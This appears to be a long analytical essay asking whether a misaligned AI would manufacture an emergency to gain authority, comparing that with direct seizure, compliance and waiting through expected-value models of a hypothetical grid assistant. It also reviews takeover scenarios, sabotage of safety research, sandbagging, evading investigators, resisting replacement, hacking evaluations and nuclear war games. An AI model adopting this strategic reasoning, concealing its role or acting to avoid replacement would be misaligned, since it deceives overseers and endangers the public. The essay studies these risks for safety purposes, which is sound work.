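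This reply works well for skills but is weaker for everything else. Learning new skills doesn't give a system a factory that nobody has built, and Sable's story shows why an AI might hesitate to improve itself even when it could. The reply also depends on research ability coming first. An AI that was good at persuasion and concealment but mediocre at research would have no quick way to acquire the abilities it lacked.

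A single outstanding ability may also be worth less than it seems. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that could only trade shares, yet came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets rather than tolerate this. Both such wealth and emergency authority depend on other people continuing to respect the rules. The grid assistant controls the power stations only as long as engineers accept that it should, so an AI that could defend its control by force would be in a much stronger position.

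### A crisis as one stage of a seizure

U3's war is part of its seizure of power, not an alternative to it, because the war improves the odds of an attack that U3 was going to make anyway. This counts against the third premise, that the AI chooses between manufacturing a crisis and seizing power.

A defender of the redundancy argument could reply that U3 would probably have won without the war, and that a stronger AI wouldn't have bothered with one. The defender could also point out that U3 used the war as a military tactic and never gained any authority from it, so the story doesn't support the idea that an AI would cause an emergency to make people hand over power.

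The second part of this reply seems right, but the first is weaker than it appears. A small improvement in the odds can be worth having when so much depends on the result. U3 had little to lose from the war as long as nobody traced it to U3, and it was about to reveal itself anyway. An AI would have a good reason not to manufacture a crisis if the crisis was likely to alert people or destroy things the AI needed. Being able to win without a crisis is a weaker reason, unless winning is practically certain.

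A crisis that wins an AI authority could also be a step towards seizing power. Karnofsky's military route is easiest for AIs that people have already put in charge of weapons, and people might do that in an emergency. An AI could accept control of a fleet of drones during an attack and then refuse to give it back. The grid assistant could do something similar on a small scale, by taking control of the power stations with the company's consent and then locking the engineers out.

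This plan would suit an AI that could keep control of the drones once it had them but couldn't take them without permission. For an AI that could take them without permission, the emergency would mostly add chances for something to go wrong, so the redundancy argument holds up well in that case. How many AIs are of each kind depends on how much harder it is to break into a military system than to keep people out of one, which probably differs between armies.

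### Dependence on human labor and industry

An AI that could defeat every army might still have a reason not to, because it runs on machines that people build and repair. *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra's January 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and replace its own robots. If AIs killed everyone before they could do all this, they would eventually stop running.

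Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how fast that number will fall in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. She thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

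Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee says that today's humanoid robots have poor hands, break down often and cost too much to repair. Even a machine that does 99% of a job needs a person nearby for the rest, and these jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there. Lee also points out that a lot of knowledge isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

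Cotra replies that robots mainly lack sufficient intelligence, which AI progress will provide. Companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on the work that chip production depends on, and a more capable AI could work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Superintelligent systems might also invent tiny self-replicating machines instead of using ordinary robots.

A lot depends on how many robots AIs would need. As a rough calculation, if factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million in the 14th. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, so 10 million might be enough by that estimate. Lee has in mind 100 million or even a billion, and they would have to be cheap and durable. If each robot lasted only a few weeks, most of the 10 million would have worn out before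 the AIs needed them.

An AI in this position might prefer consent to force because willing workers keep things running. People may strike, sabotage equipment or leave if they know an AI has conquered them, but may work harder than usual if they think they are responding to an emergency. This seems to be the best reason for a powerful AI to choose something like Sable's plan over an open attack.

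But an AI that needs human workers could force them to work, as rulers have often done. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical tasks. U3 does this in Clymer's story, recruiting criminals and cult members, watching them constantly, and relying on human labor until robots outnumber the workers several years later. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing whatever an AI tells them, though he hopes they would refuse.

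Cotra notes that if AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of workers, a small group of defectors or prisoners would be enough. Tens of millions would be much harder to coerce, especially if they had specialized skills and lived in many countries. About 3% of humanity, or roughly 240 million people, survives U3's attack. That is more than Cotra estimates AIs would need today, but the survivors are scattered and starving, and there is no reason to think the right technicians are among them.

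An AI that would rather gain power by consent does not necessarily want a crisis. People hand work over to AI in ordinary times when it saves them money, and an AI that needs their industry would lose a lot if an emergency damaged that industry. The grid assistant depends on engineers, spare parts and electricity. A blackout long enough to persuade the company to give it permanent control might also cut power to the computers it runs on.

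## Whether waiting would serve the AI better

The grid assistant might not need to cause a blackout to gain authority, because people already give AI systems more of it in ordinary times. If an emergency would help, one may happen without the assistant causing it. The redundancy argument compares manufacturing a crisis only with seizing power directly, so it leaves out the option in which the AI does its job and waits.

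### Delegation without an emergency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose most of their influence without any AI plotting to take it. A company that closely checks its AI's decisions will probably be slower and more expensive than competitors that don't, and could eventually go out of business. Governments face similar pressure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need shrinks as machines take over the work. People might stay rich while having less and less say over the economy. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

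People are delegating more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In August the company stopped asking most individual and team users to approve each action by default. An automated check now blocks actions it classes as risky and allows the rest. Users still pay some attention, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve.

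In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 exchanges, while a typical coding-agent session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Over a third of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in its survey expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. These users already use Claude often, so the general public may expect less.

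Some governments are moving in the same direction. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the agents. The government may miss this target, but no emergency prompted it.

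In the United States, staff cuts are having a similar effect. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, says the government no longer has the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He would still give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An official at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep humans in the loop.

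None of this gives the AI lasting control, because a user can switch permission checks back on and a minister can cancel a contract. The authority also goes to whichever system the customer buys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. For example, a power company might automate so much, with so many different products, that its engineers no longer understand the grid, and the grid assistant could have as little control as they do.

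Delegation may also stall. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that speeds it up but omit the feedback that would slow it down. People organise against technologies they dislike, and some resist because they feel pushed. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, with reversals and possibly major social conflict. If delegation stalled, an AI that had counted on it might have more reason to cause an emergency. But a public that had just turned against AI would be especially unlikely to grant it emergency powers.

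### A model of waiting

The worked example can include waiting if we add two rates. Suppose emergencies in which the company would turn to automatic control occur at random, *a* times a year on average, and the company replaces its assistant *r* times a year on average. The chance that an emergency occurs before the replacement is *a*/(*a* + *r*).

The assistant didn't cause that emergency, so it has no role to hide, and *a* counts only emergencies in which the company reacts in a useful way. The assistant therefore needs only the last two of the four links, receiving the new authority (0.4) and keeping it (0.5). Both hold 20% of the time.

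If there is one such emergency every five years (*a* = 0.2) and the company replaces its assistant about once a year (*r* = 1), an emergency comes in time with a chance of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167. Waiting then succeeds with a chance of 0.167 × 0.2, or about 0.033. If it fails, the AI still has what it would have got from complying, which is worth *s*:

value of waiting = 0.033 + 0.967*s*

Manufacturing a crisis is worth 0.06 + 0.44*s* to the weaker AI. Waiting is less likely to succeed but avoids the 50% risk of exposure, so it is better once *s* is above about 0.051.

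| Average time before replacement | Chance that an emergency comes first | Chance that waiting succeeds | Waiting beats manufacturing when *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 4% | 0.8% | 0.094 |
| 1 year | 17% | 3.3% | 0.051 |
| 2 years | 29% | 5.7% | 0.006 |
| 10 years | 67% | 13.3% | any value |

If the AI has ten years on average before it is replaced (*r* = 0.1), it is more than twice as likely to get lasting control by waiting as by manufacturing a crisis. In that case it should wait, no matter how little complying is worth to it.

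All this assumes that nobody notices a failed attempt to exploit an emergency. That seems reasonable for the grid assistant, which might recommend automatic control during an ice storm and be refused by the engineers. Even if half of all failures exposed the AI, the one-year threshold would rise only from 0.051 to 0.058.

The comparison slightly understates the value of manufacturing a crisis, though, because an AI whose plan fails unnoticed could go back to waiting. Allowing for this raises the one-year threshold to about 0.076, which is still below the 0.107 at which the weaker AI would choose complying over a crisis. With ten years to wait, the weaker AI should still never manufacture a crisis. The table also understates the value of waiting, because it lets the AI exploit only one emergency. If the AI could try again in each new emergency, its chance of success over an average of ten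 years would rise from 13% to about 29%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether natural emergencies suit the AI as well as one it designs. It can't choose when they happen or what kind they are. It might get a flood, for example, which would arouse little suspicion but give the company little use for an AI. If this lowered the chance of receiving authority from 0.4 to 0.1, waiting would succeed only 3.3% of the time, even if the AI had an average of ten years to wait. An AI that got very little from complying would then again do better by manufacturing a crisis.

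Voluntary delegation makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the grid assistant expects to last about a year, and there is an 8% chance that the company will give it lasting control in that time to save money. Waiting is then better than manufacturing a crisis at every value of *s*, even if the assistant could go back to waiting after a quiet failure. Eight percent may be too high, given how easily companies can take back what they delegate, but waiting can be the better choice even when delegation is unlikely.

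The stronger AI from the worked example has less reason to wait because its crisis plan usually works. If it has ten years on average before it is replaced, it does better by waiting than by manufacturing a crisis only if complying is worth more than about 0.71. If complying were its only peaceful option, the threshold would be 0.87.

### Replacement and rivals

The usual argument for haste is that an AI may not get another chance. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a hypothetical model that is newly trained and still in testing. The model expects its developers to train it into a version with different goals, and it suspects that a competitor's model is coming or may already exist. The essay concludes that such an AI would probably do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds, because its goals may otherwise have no influence on the future.

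The risk of being replaced gives an AI a reason to act soon, but manufacturing a crisis is slow. If the grid assistant needs six months to prepare and the company replaces its assistants at random times, about once a year on average, it has a 61% chance of still being there when it is ready. That lowers the plan's chance of success from 6% to about 3.6%, almost the same as waiting. If the company replaced it every two and a half months on average, the plan would succeed about 0.5% of the time and waiting about 0.8%. Rapid replacement can therefore make manufacturing a crisis a worse choice than waiting. It favours actions an AI could take within days, such as a hasty attempt to escape.

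An AI that knew its replacement date would be the most likely to manufacture a crisis out of impatience. If it had exactly a year, it could start preparing at once and have six months to spare. However, an inquiry might still be going on when its successor arrived.

An AI also loses less by being replaced if its successor has similar goals. The essay on weak AGI acknowledges that an AI might lie low if it would rather have a somewhat different misaligned AI take over than let people solve the alignment problem. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes a similar scenario in *Making deals with early schemers*. A model called CoCo-Q would like to seize power but never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages some safety research and otherwise does its job. Nine months later the company deploys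 a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

In the waiting model, how long a goal lasts depends on how often the company installs an assistant with different goals. If the company replaces the assistant every year but nine in ten successors share its goal, the goal lasts ten years on average. Those successors also don't need to inherit a plan, since assistants with the same goal can exploit an ice storm without communicating.

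Redwood doubts that an AI can count on its successor having similar goals, since developers can change the training data between models. Even if the goals were similar, that wouldn't help an AI that cares about its own survival. The AI could try to shape its successor, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers failed to shape the AI itself even while working openly.

Rival AIs also give an AI a reason not to wait, since a rival that takes control would end the AI's chances, as replacement would. But they also give it a reason not to manufacture a crisis, because people might give the emergency authority to a rival instead. If that risk cut the AI's chance of receiving the authority from 0.4 to 0.2, manufacturing a crisis would be better than complying only if *s* were below about 0.057. An AI that is at risk from a rival would do better to sabotage the rival, as Sable does before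 releasing its virus, or to seize power first if it can.

### Oversight and impatience

An AI might also hurry because it expects people to get better at detecting misalignment, but they may not. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built a model of the race between oversight and misbehaviour in which AI systems do a growing share of AI development. Some of that work is cooperative and some is uncooperative, meaning it makes future systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident.

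With EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI work, above the 10% the group treats as high risk. If accidents are half as common as it estimates, the share stays just under 10%. The group says both success and failure are plausible. It treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which isn't true today and makes the results look worse.

If uncooperative behaviour does spread, a misaligned AI gains by waiting. In EleutherAI's model, people lose control gradually, and nobody has to cause an emergency. On the median failing path, 20% of AI behaviour is uncooperative about 1.4 years after AI begins contributing as much as people do to AI development. An AI that expected this could keep working. If it expected oversight to improve instead, it would have reason to act early.

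*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* gives a simpler condition for when misaligned AIs spread. Aligned AIs in its model leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything unless monitors catch them and take part of it. Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 20% of each one's resources. The expected penalty is 10%, so misaligned AIs will spread if aligned ones leave people more than 10%. A misaligned AI under weak monitoring can gain ground by keeping a little more than its share, without doing anything dramatic.

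Future improvements in oversight are also a particular problem for an AI that manufactures a crisis, because evidence of what it did remains. EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old models and the conditions in which they worked, so that researchers can examine them later with better methods. An AI that caused a blackout this year could hide its part from today's investigators and still lose its authority after a better audit in two years. An AI that had waited would have less to hide, though an audit might still reveal its goals.

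Waiting is worth less to an AI whose goals discount the future. The waiting model can treat discounting as a kind of replacement risk, because an AI that values success 10% less for each year of delay is roughly like one with an extra 10% yearly risk of replacement. But discounting also makes a slow crisis plan worth less, so an impatient AI may want neither to wait nor to pursue such a plan.

Even in Saklakov's model, where a takeover always works, an AI has to be fairly patient. If a takeover means giving up only one period's reward and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, a takeover is worthwhile only if the AI values the next period at more than about 91% of the present one. With a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold falls to about 76%. A crisis plan would require more patience because it can fail and takes much longer than one period.

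In the same model, an AI does best to confront people immediately or never, because the risk of shutdown and the losses from a takeover stay constant. Real circumstances change, however, and in Christiano's accounts a war or natural disaster gives the AI its opportunity. An AI that expects such an event has a reason to wait that the model leaves out.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

People could try to make peaceful behaviour more rewarding. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to offer a misaligned AI money or computing power for doing its job in good faith, or at least for turning itself in. Redwood suggests paying into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI might show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research or report security flaws it knows about. Most of the money would stay invested until people could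 check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

In the worked example, an offer works by raising *s*, the AI's expected payoff from complying. Suppose the weaker AI expects replacement within about a year, can go back to waiting after a quiet failure, and has an *s* of 0.03. Its better choice is to manufacture a crisis. If people then offer it another 0.1, and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will honour the offer, *s* rises to 0.08. This is just above the threshold of 0.076, so its better choice is now to wait.

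But the AI would still exploit an emergency if one occurred. As long as nobody notices failed attempts, it loses nothing by trying, and no offer short of full control would change that. If half of failed attempts led to exposure and the loss of its payments, the AI would stop exploiting emergencies once *s* was above about a third. Offers therefore work much better when people also investigate what AI systems recommend in an emergency.

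An AI that turns itself in also gives up the option to wait, so it should ask for more. If complying is worth 0.1, waiting is worth about 0.13 to an AI with a year left on average and 0.22 to one with ten years. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that people will honor the deal, and expects to get nothing if they don't, the first would want an offer worth at least 0.26 and the second at least 0.44. This supports Redwood's view that early misaligned AIs are good candidates for deals, since they expect newer models to replace them and have few other options.

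Whether people have enough to make such offers depends on the AI's attitude to risk. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, 0.26 means about a quarter of everything it could hope to control. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, such an AI with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would want more than half the universe in return for staying peaceful. It might well not believe that anyone would give it that much.

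They also describe an extremely risk-averse AI, for which the first few hundred dollars matter more than everything beyond them. With a 50% chance of a takeover and a 51% chance that people honour the deal, it would cooperate for about $394, or roughly ten cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. On its scale of values, 0.26 and 0.44 correspond to only about $30 and $58. Nobody yet knows whether developers can reliably train AIs to be this risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill think there is a fair chance, partly because even a loose approximation would make many deals possible.

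Redwood thinks the main obstacle to deals is that people have difficulty making promises AIs can believe, and recommends making some payments immediately to build a record of honesty. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* raises the opposite worry, that a much more capable AI won't keep its promises to people. In that model, an AI gives people something in return for their cooperation only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere, so people lose their bargaining power as they become easier to replace. Today's grid assistant might keep a deal because it needs engineers, but if a system could run the grid alone, the deal would depend on how much that system cared about keeping its word.

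Deferred payments also give the AI an interest in stability. Redwood compares them to equity in a future that people still control. A blackout or a war could destroy the foundation that holds the money, or bring to power a government that refuses to pay, even if nobody suspected the AI of causing the crisis.

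## Which AI systems might still choose or attempt it

Most AI systems have something better to do than manufacture a crisis. A weak AI usually gains more by complying, a patient one by waiting, and a very strong one by seizing power directly. The worked example can show which systems that leaves. Let *P* be the chance that a crisis plan succeeds, *E* the chance that it leads to exposure, and *q* the chance that a direct seizure would succeed. Complying is worth *s*, on a scale where exposure is worth 0 and lasting control is worth 1. If we leave waiting aside for a moment, a crisis is the best option when

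(*q* − *P*)/(1 − *P* − *E*) < *s* < *P*/(*P* + *E*)

The AI does better to seize power below the lower limit and to comply above the upper limit. The limits are 0 and about 0.107 for the weaker AI, and about 0.59 and 0.87 for the stronger AI.

The upper limit equals the share of successes among crises that end in either success or exposure. If *q* is higher than that share, a crisis is never the best option, whatever complying is worth. The redundancy argument therefore holds only if the stronger AI's direct seizure works at least 87% of the time, but in the example it works 80% of the time.

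### The kind of AI that fits

The AI most likely to fall within these limits has uneven capabilities. It is good enough at hacking to cause an emergency and persuasive enough to get people to accept its account of it, but too weak in the physical world to hold anything by force. People already use it for the kind of help the emergency would require. It also expects to be replaced fairly soon and gets little from doing its job.

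Suppose the grid assistant fits this description. The company has an 80% chance of responding as the assistant predicted and an 80% chance of giving it the new authority. The assistant's chances of escaping identification and of keeping the authority are still 50% each. The plan then succeeds 16% of the time, and manufacturing a crisis is better for the assistant than complying if *s* is below about 0.24, more than twice the weaker AI's limit.

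The option of waiting narrows this range. If the assistant has a year on average before the company replaces it, a crisis is its best option only when *s* is below about 0.19. If it has ten years, waiting is its best option however little it gets from complying. An assistant with only a few days left couldn't prepare a blackout and a false account of its cause, so the range covers systems that are short of time but still have enough to prepare.

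Some of these conditions also work against each other, so fewer systems will meet all of them than one might guess from looking at each separately. A company that would turn to its assistant in an emergency is probably happy with it, and so less likely to replace it soon. An AI known for its hacking ability will be an early suspect in a cyberattack.

### Sabotage by human-level AI

People worried that AI could be dangerous below the level of superintelligence well before current systems existed. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described one version of this worry in a 2024 essay written in a personal capacity, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. He expected most of the direct risk of takeover to come from more intelligent systems, but thought the decisive mistake might come earlier, when AIs of roughly human ability replace people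 in most alignment research.

In one of his scenarios, a fictional company called MAGMA has a misaligned model run safety experiments on itself. The model mislabels signs of its own deception and adds bugs that make the experiments look more successful than they were. MAGMA finds some of the bugs but assumes they are ordinary mistakes. In another scenario, a model used inside the US government deliberately does poorly on some tasks and says it needs secret information to finish them. Employees provide the information, and copies of the model pass it to China.

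To do these things, a model has to understand its situation, make a plan, follow it consistently across many copies and avoid suspicion. Manufacturing a crisis requires much the same abilities. The second scenario resembles a falsely reported crisis on a very small scale, since the model invents a difficulty to get access.

But neither scenario involves an emergency, which counts against the crisis plan. A model that can corrupt the tests for its own misalignment may be able to get itself deployed, or pass its goals to its successors, without a public disaster that would bring in investigators. Hubinger considers whether such a model might start a war, but calls this "a pretty difficult task" because the model would probably have to manipulate the public in several countries as well as individual leaders. An AI like the grid assistant, which has no access to its developer's research, is therefore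 more likely to find a crisis appealing.

Commenters on the essay raised two objections that are in tension. The first was that developers would probably catch a model before its sabotage worked, for instance by having a less capable model they trust check its work, and would then be on their guard. The second was that Hubinger's precautions were too expensive. He proposed that companies stop using such a model for everyday work until they could make a strong case that this was safe. One commenter called these restrictions "wildly unaffordable" and suggested treating the model like an outside contractor instead. If companies find careful oversight too expensive, they are less likely to catch a saboteur early. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides, since OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its agents in June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

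Hubinger thought people could probably recover from any single act of sabotage as long as they found evidence of it. That applies only partly to a manufactured crisis. A company that learned its AI had caused a blackout could take back control of its grid, but it couldn't undo the harm.

He also proposed a test that might help measure the danger. One copy of a model would write a plan for manipulating a simulated company, and other copies would carry it out without consulting one another. The test would be hard enough that most unprepared human teams would fail but some well-prepared ones would succeed. A similar exercise could show whether copies of the grid assistant can stick to a shared false account. It would show less about how officials respond, because an umpire would often have to decide whether an attempt to persuade them had worked.

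### Conquerors who profited from disorder

Small forces have sometimes gained enormously from other people's troubles. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years he and his allies had defeated the Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

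Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. Such forces got much of their strength from local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local ones. An AI that is weak in the physical world might rely on people in the same way. Kokotajlo imagined a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge.

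Cortés also had little to gain by giving up, which corresponds to a low *s* in the worked example. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor had sent a force to arrest him.

However, these men mostly exploited disorder they hadn't planned. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and an epidemic, and Cortés found cities that already resented Aztec rule. They also used armed force from the start. Their success is better evidence for waiting until an opponent is in trouble than for causing the trouble.

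In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that the essay underrated disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a huge share of the people in both American empires, including between 60% and 90% of the Incas within a few years, according to a source he quoted. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Barnett argued that a society that loses 90% of its people more or less stops functioning, rather than just becoming a tenth as strong.

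Kokotajlo replied that the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He also thought that Cortés had made a good deal of progress before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

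The crisis plan has a problem whether Kokotajlo or Barnett is right. If Kokotajlo is right, a small force doesn't need disorder to win, so an AI with a modest advantage may have no reason to create any. If Barnett is right, the Spanish conquests succeeded mostly because of disaster, but a disaster on that scale would also kill many of the technicians an AI depends on. The Spanish could live off the land they conquered, while an AI needs chip factories and power stations.

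The comparison also depends on experience. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquistadors did well partly because the Spanish and Portuguese had carried out conquests before and the people they attacked hadn't faced one. No AI has taken over a country, and people have been writing about the possibility for decades.

### Where present systems stand

Present systems come closest to the dangerous profile in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack test on the institute's hardest simulated company network to date. The institute's earlier tests included a weak point for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models still broke in without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs.

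| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

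Several test conditions favored the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, though still no passwords. Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

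The lack of defenders in Zero Energy is the most important limitation for judging whether an AI could manufacture a crisis. An AI that causes an emergency has to stay hidden afterwards, and Zero Energy didn't test whether the models could avoid detection. The network also belonged to a fictional research company, and breaking into it is different from controlling the equipment in a power station.

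Another outside test shows that the models' hacking ability is uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* included attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

OpenAI's own risk assessments give these models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's report on the GPT-6.2 models, published on 17 November, says that both have. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals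 only to approved security specialists and continues to monitor its use.

A "Critical" rating describes what a model can do when asked, not whether it would cause harm on its own initiative. Refusals and vetting are meant to stop people from misusing the model and would do little about a misaligned AI that a power company had already installed. Monitoring could help with both misuse and misalignment.

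It is harder to say how persuasive present systems would be in an emergency. An AI that people already rely on may not need to be unusually persuasive. Hubinger points out that an employee who regularly shares documents with a model could easily share a secret one by accident, so a model could probably get someone to do it on purpose. Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests but reject many of its plans, and giving an AI control of a power grid is more like approving a plan. The agents that sent deceptive emails during the British test in July were willing to deceive people, but that doesn't mean they were good at it. None of this evidence shows whether an AI could persuade experienced engineers during a blackout.

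AI systems are also moving into positions where people might turn to them in an emergency. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work on using advanced models to defend public bodies against cyberattacks. If this becomes routine, a large cyberattack will increase demand for a tool officials already have. Participants in RAND's exercises also expected to need AI defenses, although they wanted to disconnect machines they suspected.

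Current AI systems are strong at hacking, weak in the physical world and unproven at the persuasion and concealment that manufacturing a crisis would require. Suppose the well-placed grid assistant had only a 20% chance of escaping identification because its operators keep good records. Its plan would then succeed about 6% of the time, and it would do better by complying if *s* were above about 0.07.

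### Attempting a plan that probably won't work

An AI might try to manufacture a crisis even when it has better options. It might overestimate its chance of success, as language models often overestimate the likelihood of rare events. The risk grows with the number of systems in use, because the systems that act will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances.

Suppose ten power companies use similar assistants, and each assistant wrongly decides to cause a blackout with the weaker AI's 6% chance of success. If they all act at once and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. If they act one after another, and the companies disconnect all of them as soon as they identify one as the culprit, that chance falls to about 11%. A plan with poor odds for each assistant can therefore seriously endanger the public, and companies can greatly reduce the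 danger by quickly telling one another about incidents.

An AI might also cause a crisis by imitating a story. Language models learn from text that includes fiction and essays about AIs that cause disasters. A model in a situation that resembles one of these stories might act out the next part without a stable goal that the disaster would serve. Offers of payment would do little to prevent this, because the model's behavior would depend on how the situation looked rather than on what it stood to gain. The model would probably also be bad at concealing its role, since a story can leave out the months of investigation that would follow a real disaster.

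Recent tests show that AI systems sometimes attack people and organizations without authorization, even when this serves no obvious long-term purpose. The British test in July involved seven models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

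The agents in the July test were given a hacking challenge to solve, so it isn't surprising that they tried to hack things. An assistant that forecasts electricity demand might never do anything similar. But the incident shows that a system can harm outsiders while only trying to finish a task, so it is risky to assume that an AI will cause harm only when that is its best strategy.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

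War games give some idea of how language models choose under pressure. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes two earlier studies that found them aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers presented the scenario.

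Payne wanted to see how models behave over a longer conflict, in which they can build reputations and learn about an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

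At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear weapons or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model deliberately chose full nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without. A company that tested its assistant only under ordinary conditions might therefore learn little about how the assistant would behave shortly before being replaced.

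The models also sometimes described a danger and then ignored it. Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it didn't expect one, and the opponent then struck. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and escalated sharply in the same turn. An AI that can explain what is wrong with a crisis plan might still go ahead with it.

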